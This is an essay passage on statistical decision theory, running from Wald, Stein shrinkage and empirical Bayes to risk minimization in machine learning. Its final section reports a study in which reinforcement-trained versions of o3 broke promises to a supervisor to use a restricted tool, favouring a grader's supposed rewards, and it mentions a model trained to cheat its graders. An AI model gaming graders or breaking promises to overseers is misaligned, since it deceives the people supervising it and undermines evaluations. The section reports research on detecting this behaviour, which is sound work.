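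The theorem also does not imply that anyone believes the prior. The prior behind the minimax estimate of a defect rate, for example, is a by-product of the calculation, much as Wald said, and it changes with the size of the sample. It is centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for a sample of 100 items and 0.05 for a sample of 10,000. A person who held these priors as opinions would become surer that half the items are defective merely by planning a larger inspection.

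As the estimate of a single normal mean showed, an admissible rule need not be Bayes when the theorem's conditions fail. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, restored the connection by allowing priors that give some states an infinitesimal probability, one greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Every admissible rule is then Bayes among all ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, possibly infinitesimal. This settles the mathematical relation very generally, but such priors are even harder to interpret as somebody's opinion.

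### Estimating many means at once

Wald's first principle, admissibility, rules out one of the most familiar estimates in statistics. Suppose a statistician measures p unrelated quantities once each, with normal errors of unit variance, and estimates each mean by its own measurement. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, the risk is p. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, Wald's student Charles Stein (1956) proved that this estimate is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more. Stein had been convinced that the estimate must be admissible until conversations with John Tukey and Herbert Robbins weakened that belief.

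The reason lies in the total. Measurement error adds p, on average, to the sum of the squared measurements, so taken together the measurements tend to lie too far from zero. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, corrected for this by multiplying every measurement by

1 − b/S,

where S is the sum of the squared measurements and b is a positive constant. For three or more means, they found that the risk is

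p − [2(p − 2)b − b²] × expected value of 1/S.

The bracket is positive for any b between 0 and 2(p − 2), and it is largest at b = p − 2, the value in the James–Stein estimator. With two means, no such b exists. With ten measurements whose squares add up to 16, the multiplier is 1 − 8/16, so the statistician halves every measurement.

If all ten means are zero, the James–Stein risk is 2, against 10 for the usual estimate. If all ten are 1, it is about 6.2, and if all ten are 3, it is about 9.3. The risk approaches 10 as the means move away from zero but never reaches it, so the usual estimate is inadmissible. Both estimates are still minimax, because no estimate has a maximum risk below 10. A minimax rule can therefore be inadmissible.

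The statistician could shrink the measurements towards any point chosen in advance, not only zero, and would gain most if the true means were near that point. Stein concluded that any admissible estimate of three or more means involves an arbitrary choice. The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible, because when S is below p − 2 the multiplier is negative and the estimates have the opposite sign to the measurements.

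A lower total risk can also come with a large error in one estimate. If one of a hundred means is 10 and the rest are zero, the estimator roughly halves every measurement, which lowers the total risk from 100 to about 50. But it estimates the large mean at about 5, so the squared error there is about 25 instead of 1. A hospital group that wants accurate figures overall might accept this, but the one exceptional hospital would not. Stein noted that if the loss is the single largest error, little or no improvement may be possible.

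A prior makes the shrinking easier to understand. Suppose the means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. As with a single mean, the Bayes estimate shrinks each measurement, multiplying it by 1 − 1/(v + 1). A statistician who doesn't know v can estimate 1/(v + 1) by (p − 2)/S, which has the right expected value. The James–Stein estimator uses this estimate, so it comes close to the Bayes estimate without requiring the value of v. With ten means and v = 1, the average risk is 5 for the Bayes estimate, 6 for James–Stein and 10 for the usual estimate.

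Methods that estimate the prior from many similar problems have the name empirical Bayes, from Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. Robbins agreed with Wald that a prior is usually unknown, even where it exists, but saw that a recurring problem leaves evidence about it. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model of random events at a constant rate, he didn't even need to assume a shape for the prior. His estimate of the rate behind a count of x is

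(x + 1) × (number of cases with count x + 1)/(number of cases with count x).

Suppose that 700 of a factory's 1,000 machines had no faults last year and 210 had one. The usual estimate of the fault rate for a machine with no faults is zero. Robbins's estimate is 210/700, or 0.3 faults a year, because some of those machines were lucky. The possible gain in accuracy is large when the rates are similar. In one of Robbins's examples, the rates have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the Bayes estimate has an average squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for the count itself. Robbins left open how close his formula's error comes to that of the Bayes estimate. The ratio in his formula is unreliable when few cases share a count.

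Robbins's prior is a frequency, so empirical Bayes answers Wald's objection without using Savage's personal probabilities. The method doesn't help a physicist estimate a single particle mass unless that measurement belongs to a group of similar ones.

### Fisher's objection

Ronald Fisher rejected the whole approach for science. In 1955 he wrote that "in inductive inference we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments", and he did not assume that anyone could evaluate the consequences. Unlike a manufacturer, who knows what will happen to a batch of goods, a scientist who publishes a measurement cannot foresee who will rely on it or for what.

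Savage had taken the opposite view in 1951, that all statistical problems, including inference, are problems of action. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, likewise gave action a central place in science. Publishing a result or abandoning a hypothesis is a choice that can turn out badly. This reply shows that scientists act, but it doesn't provide the numbers that Fisher said were missing.

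Bayesians have a better answer, because their procedure doesn't combine the evidence with the losses until the last step. A scientist can publish a posterior and let each reader apply their own losses. Suppose the posterior probability that a lot is bad is 0.4. An inspector who assigns a loss of 10 to accepting a bad lot and 5 to rejecting a good one rejects it, while an inspector who considers the two errors equally serious accepts it. Minimax doesn't allow this separation, because the rule depends on the loss function from the start.

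Readers may still reject the scientist's prior. *The Analogy Between Decision and Inference* similarly complains that most theories of inference or decision assume a lone investigator, while a working statistician also has to convince other people. With only two states, the scientist can avoid the dispute by reporting how much more probable the data are in one state than in the other, which is 4 to 1 for a failed lot test. Readers can then supply their own prior and losses. With many unknown quantities, no single ratio contains all the evidence, so readers need the full likelihood, which is the probability of the data in every state, to apply their own priors.

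## Learning a predictor from examples by minimizing average loss

Both the Bayesian and the scientist who reports a full likelihood need to know how probable the data are in each state. For many practical problems, nobody knows this. An engineer cannot write down the probability of every pattern of ink people make when they write a 7, but can collect thousands of images of digits, each labeled with the correct digit. Machine learning uses such examples to choose a predictor, a function that assigns an answer to each new input, usually by looking for one with a low average loss on the examples.

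### How decision theory reached machine learning

The engineer C. K. Chow followed Wald closely in an early application, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), which treated reading blurred or badly printed characters as a statistical decision. Chow measured the consequences of each answer with a "weight function", Wald's term, and derived the system with the lowest expected risk. The system may also decline to answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for passing the image to a clerk, the system should name the most probable character only when its posterior probability is at least 0.9, because below that the expected loss from naming it is more than 0.1.

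Chow's system is a Bayes rule, so it requires the frequency of each character and the probability of each image given the character. Vladimir Vapnik, who developed a theory of learning with Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow from the late 1960s, assumed that these probabilities are unknown. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, considers inputs x and outcomes y that come independently from a fixed distribution. If a predictor f has loss L(y,f(x)) on one case, its risk is

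R(f) = expected value of L(y,f(x)) on a new case.

The engineer cannot calculate R(f) without knowing the distribution. Vapnik therefore replaces it with the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training examples:

E(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ,f(xᵢ)).

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the predictor from a fixed class that has the lowest average loss on the examples, E(f). Vapnik (1999) explains in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that two much older methods are special cases. ERM with squared error is the method of least squares. If the predictor outputs probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, ERM is Fisher's method of maximum likelihood.

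ERM shares the terms "loss" and "risk" with Wald's theory, but this is weak evidence that it came from him. The reference list of Vapnik's *Principles* does not include Wald, although it has only seven entries. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, call ERM a direct descendant of the method of moments, M-estimation and minimum distance estimation. These methods estimate a feature of a population by the same feature of a sample, an approach Arthur Goldberger called the analogy principle in 1968.

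Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces the argument behind ERM to a 1945 paper by Wald and cites a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart for its development in machine learning. The two accounts are compatible because each covers one half of ERM. In Wald's theory, the ideal predictor for someone who knows the probabilities chooses the action with the lowest expected loss for each input. The analogy principle is to replace an unknown expectation with an average over examples.

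David Haussler, a computer scientist at Santa Cruz, borrowed explicitly from decision theory. In 1984 Leslie Valiant had proposed a model of learning in which an unknown rule labels every example 0 or 1, and the learner must find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right. Between 1989 and 1992 Haussler extended this model to arbitrary outcomes, actions and losses, citing textbooks of statistical decision theory and calling the possible distributions "states of nature". In one of his examples, betting on horses, the input is a race, the action is a bet, the outcome is the first three finishers, and the loss is the money lost.

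### Translating Wald's terms

Learning from examples fits Wald's scheme as follows:

| Wald's theory | Learning from examples |
|---|---|
| State of nature | Joint distribution of inputs and outcomes |
| Observations | Training set |
| Action | Predictor |
| Loss of an action in a state | Predictor's expected loss on a new case |
| Decision rule | Learning method, such as ERM |
| Risk | Expected loss on a new case, averaged over training sets |

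"Risk" therefore can mean the expected loss of one fixed predictor, as in Vapnik's usage, or the expected loss of the method that chooses the predictor, averaged over training sets, as in Wald's. Suppose one predictor is wrong on 10 percent of new cases and another on 20 percent, so their risks in Vapnik's sense are 0.10 and 0.20. If ERM selects the better predictor on 80 percent of training sets and the worse one on the rest, its risk in Wald's sense is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

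Haussler used "decision rule" for the predictor, which assigns an action to every input. This agrees with Wald's usage in Chow's problem, where the probabilities are taken as known and the new image is the only observation. When the predictor must be learned from examples, the training set is the observation, and Wald's decision rule is the whole procedure that turns those examples into a predictor.

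ERM is only one such procedure. An engineer could instead put a prior on the joint distributions and minimize posterior expected loss, or ignore the examples and always use the same predictor. ERM can be inadmissible. With total squared error as the loss, ERM over constant predictions gives the sample means, which Stein proved inadmissible for estimating three or more normal means.

### When a low training loss is reliable

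The empirical risk of a predictor fixed in advance is usually close to its true risk. But a predictor chosen from many because it has the lowest empirical risk may have done well by luck. Suppose 1,000 predictors independently guess the outcomes of ten fair coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is a 62 percent chance that at least one does. ERM would then choose a predictor with a perfect record, which would be wrong on about half of future tosses.

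More examples reduce this danger. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the empirical risk of a single predictor differs from its true risk by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of K predictors is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. Setting that sum, 2Ke^(−2nε²), equal to 0.05 gives

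ε = √[ln(2K/0.05)/(2n)].

For 1,000 predictors and 1,000 examples, ε is 0.073, so with 95 percent confidence every predictor's empirical risk is within 0.073 of its true risk. With 10,000 examples, ε is 0.023.

The chosen predictor's true risk is then at most 0.073 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best predictor in the class, and the best predictor's empirical risk is at most 0.073 above its true risk. The true risk of ERM's choice is therefore at most 0.146 above that of the best predictor in the class, or at most 0.046 above it with 10,000 examples. Like a bound on maximum regret, this bound holds for every joint distribution. But it compares the chosen predictor only with others in the class, all of which may be poor.

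Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain a good predictor, but also makes it more likely that some predictor will do well on the training examples by luck. Going from 1,000 predictors to a million raises the gap for 1,000 examples only from 0.073 to 0.094. The gap is not limited in this way for a class that contains every possible function. As long as no input appears with two different answers, some function in that class has zero empirical risk because it gives the right answer on every training example, yet it gives the wrong answer everywhere else.

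Many useful classes are infinite but still limited. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured their flexibility by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. A straight line can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided they do not lie on one line, but no four points in all sixteen. The VC dimension of such lines is therefore 3, and for linear rules that use k measurements it is k + 1. For a class of dimension h, Vapnik gives a margin by which the true error rate may exceed the training error rate:

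√{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln 0.05]/n}, with 95 percent confidence.

For linear rules with ten measurements, the bound is 0.27 for 1,000 examples and 0.10 for 10,000. The bound holds even for the worst distribution, so the actual gap is often much smaller.

Vapnik's remedy for small samples, structural risk minimization, arranges classes from simple to complex and chooses the one with the lowest sum of training error and margin. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, is a common way to limit a neural network. Vapnik reported that a network trained by ERM misread 5.1 percent of 2,007 test images of digits from US mail, while versions of it with added restrictions misread 4.1 and 3.95 percent. People misread about 2.5 percent. The bounds explain less about many present-day networks, which are flexible enough to fit their training examples perfectly but still predict well.

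### Training loss and the cost of a decision

Wald's loss measured how bad an error would be for the user. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, describes how the word acquired another use in machine learning. Around 1960 Frank Rosenblatt trained the perceptron, an early neural network, by comparing its response with a desired one. In the 1980s researchers used backpropagation to calculate from such errors how to adjust every weight in a network with several layers. Loss became a signal for improving a machine's performance on a task, and the choice of loss function came to define the task.

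Wald left the choice of loss to the person who would bear the consequences, whereas an engineer may choose a loss because it is easy to minimize. A count of errors is hard to minimize because a tiny change in a network's weights usually leaves the count the same, which gives no indication of how to adjust them. Engineers therefore train the network on a smooth substitute for the count.

Even a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors may make the wrong decision. It accepts a lot that has a 0.4 chance of being bad, because "good" is more probable. With the inspector's losses, the expected loss is 4 for accepting and 3 for rejecting. The classifier rejects a lot only when the chance of "bad" exceeds 1/2, but under the inspector's losses rejecting is better once that chance exceeds 1/3.

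Giving more serious errors more weight in training is an obvious remedy, but Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) found in *Modeling Machine Learning* that it can backfire. They retrained a well-known network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 112,120 images, about 1.3 percent of which showed the disease. In theory, the weights should only shift the network's scores. If pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as the others, an X-ray with a 1 percent chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.5, which a user could convert back to 1 percent. But the scores contained less information when the weight on pneumonia was too high.

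A hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm may therefore do better to train with more equal weights, then apply its 99-to-1 weighting to the resulting probabilities. Bayesians likewise recommend assessing the evidence first and applying the losses last. Caplin and colleagues studied only one network and one disease, so the best weights for other problems have to be found by experiment.

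### Judging decisions by averages

Even with the right loss function, ERM minimizes only the average loss. Recht examines the consequences of this in a long dispute about whether statistical rules predict people's behaviour better than experts do. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that they do, provided both receive the same data and the question has a few possible answers. A later review of 136 comparisons found that the rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of cases and roughly equal to the experts in 48 percent. The experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent.

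Recht argues that the scoring method almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 70 of them will succeed. A forecaster who must give them all the same probability, and who is scored by average squared error, does best by choosing 0.7. If the future resembles the past, a table of past success rates will give a figure close to that. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the measure of success already determines the best procedure.

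Experts may know something that the table omits. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that an expert might notice this, but insisted on checking how often experts were right to make such exceptions. Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out.

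These are separate complaints. If the loss function omits a benefit, a user can change the function to include it. Concern for the individual is an objection to expected loss itself, which both Wald and machine learning use. Dominitz and Manski mention judging a rule by a quantile of its losses instead of their mean, an alternative that has received little attention.

### When the population changes

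The guarantees for ERM assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose an engineer learned to follow the lot test when 20 percent of lots were bad and the average loss was 1.2. The supplier then improves, and only 5 percent of lots are bad. Following the test now gives an average loss of 1.05, while accepting every lot would give 0.5. Someone who monitors only the predictor's average loss will see that it has fallen and may not notice that accepting every lot is now better.

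Testing on held-out examples does not reveal the problem either. In cross-validation, engineers divide their examples into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat this for each part, but every part comes from the old population. Dominitz and Manski propose replacing such tests with Wald's theory. They define a state of nature as a pair of populations, one that generates the training set and one that the user wants to predict. The user lists the pairs that seem possible and calculates a method's average loss over training sets for each pair. Dominitz and Manski favour choosing the method with the smallest maximum regret.

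In the lot example, suppose the future share of bad lots could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. Following the test has a maximum regret of 0.55, at 5 percent, while accepting every lot has a maximum regret of 2.6, at 40 percent. Following the test is therefore the minimax regret choice of the two policies, although it would be the wrong choice if the supplier improved.

The calculation is much harder for a realistic predictor. Dominitz and Manski suggest estimating average loss by simulation, which means repeatedly generating a training set, running the learning method on it and recording the loss. With 1,000 training sets for each of 100 pairs of populations, the engineer must train the predictor 100,000 times. This is feasible for a simple formula but not for a large neural network. Finding the best of all possible methods is harder still. Dominitz and Manski know of no general way to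 do it, but they note that users can often evaluate simple methods already in use. The user must also decide which populations are possible, which cannot be determined from the training set.

Technology companies commonly deal with change by retraining their predictors on recent data, which helps only after the change has begun to appear in the data. Recht notes that medical risk scores, by contrast, may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

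### When the score is a poor stand-in for the aim

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, which makes it a good measure of how well the model forecasts.

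A language model forecasts what people write. If 70 percent of texts complete a sentence with a popular mistake, the ideal predictor gives that mistake a probability of 0.7. A low log loss therefore does not show that a model's answers are true or useful.

Developers then train the models by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. As long as the two match, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions.

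Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues described a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish a coding task.

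In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during the run, though by different amounts, while preferences between other authorities changed much less.

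Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a different model that other researchers had trained to cheat its graders. As expected, the average shift towards the grader's preference was larger than in the unmodified model, at 86 percentage points instead of 33. The o3 experiments used invented documents and versions of the model without safety training, so they do not show how often a released model breaks promises. But they show why a high score on an honesty test may be hard to interpret, because a model that does whatever it expects graders to reward can pass for that reason alone.
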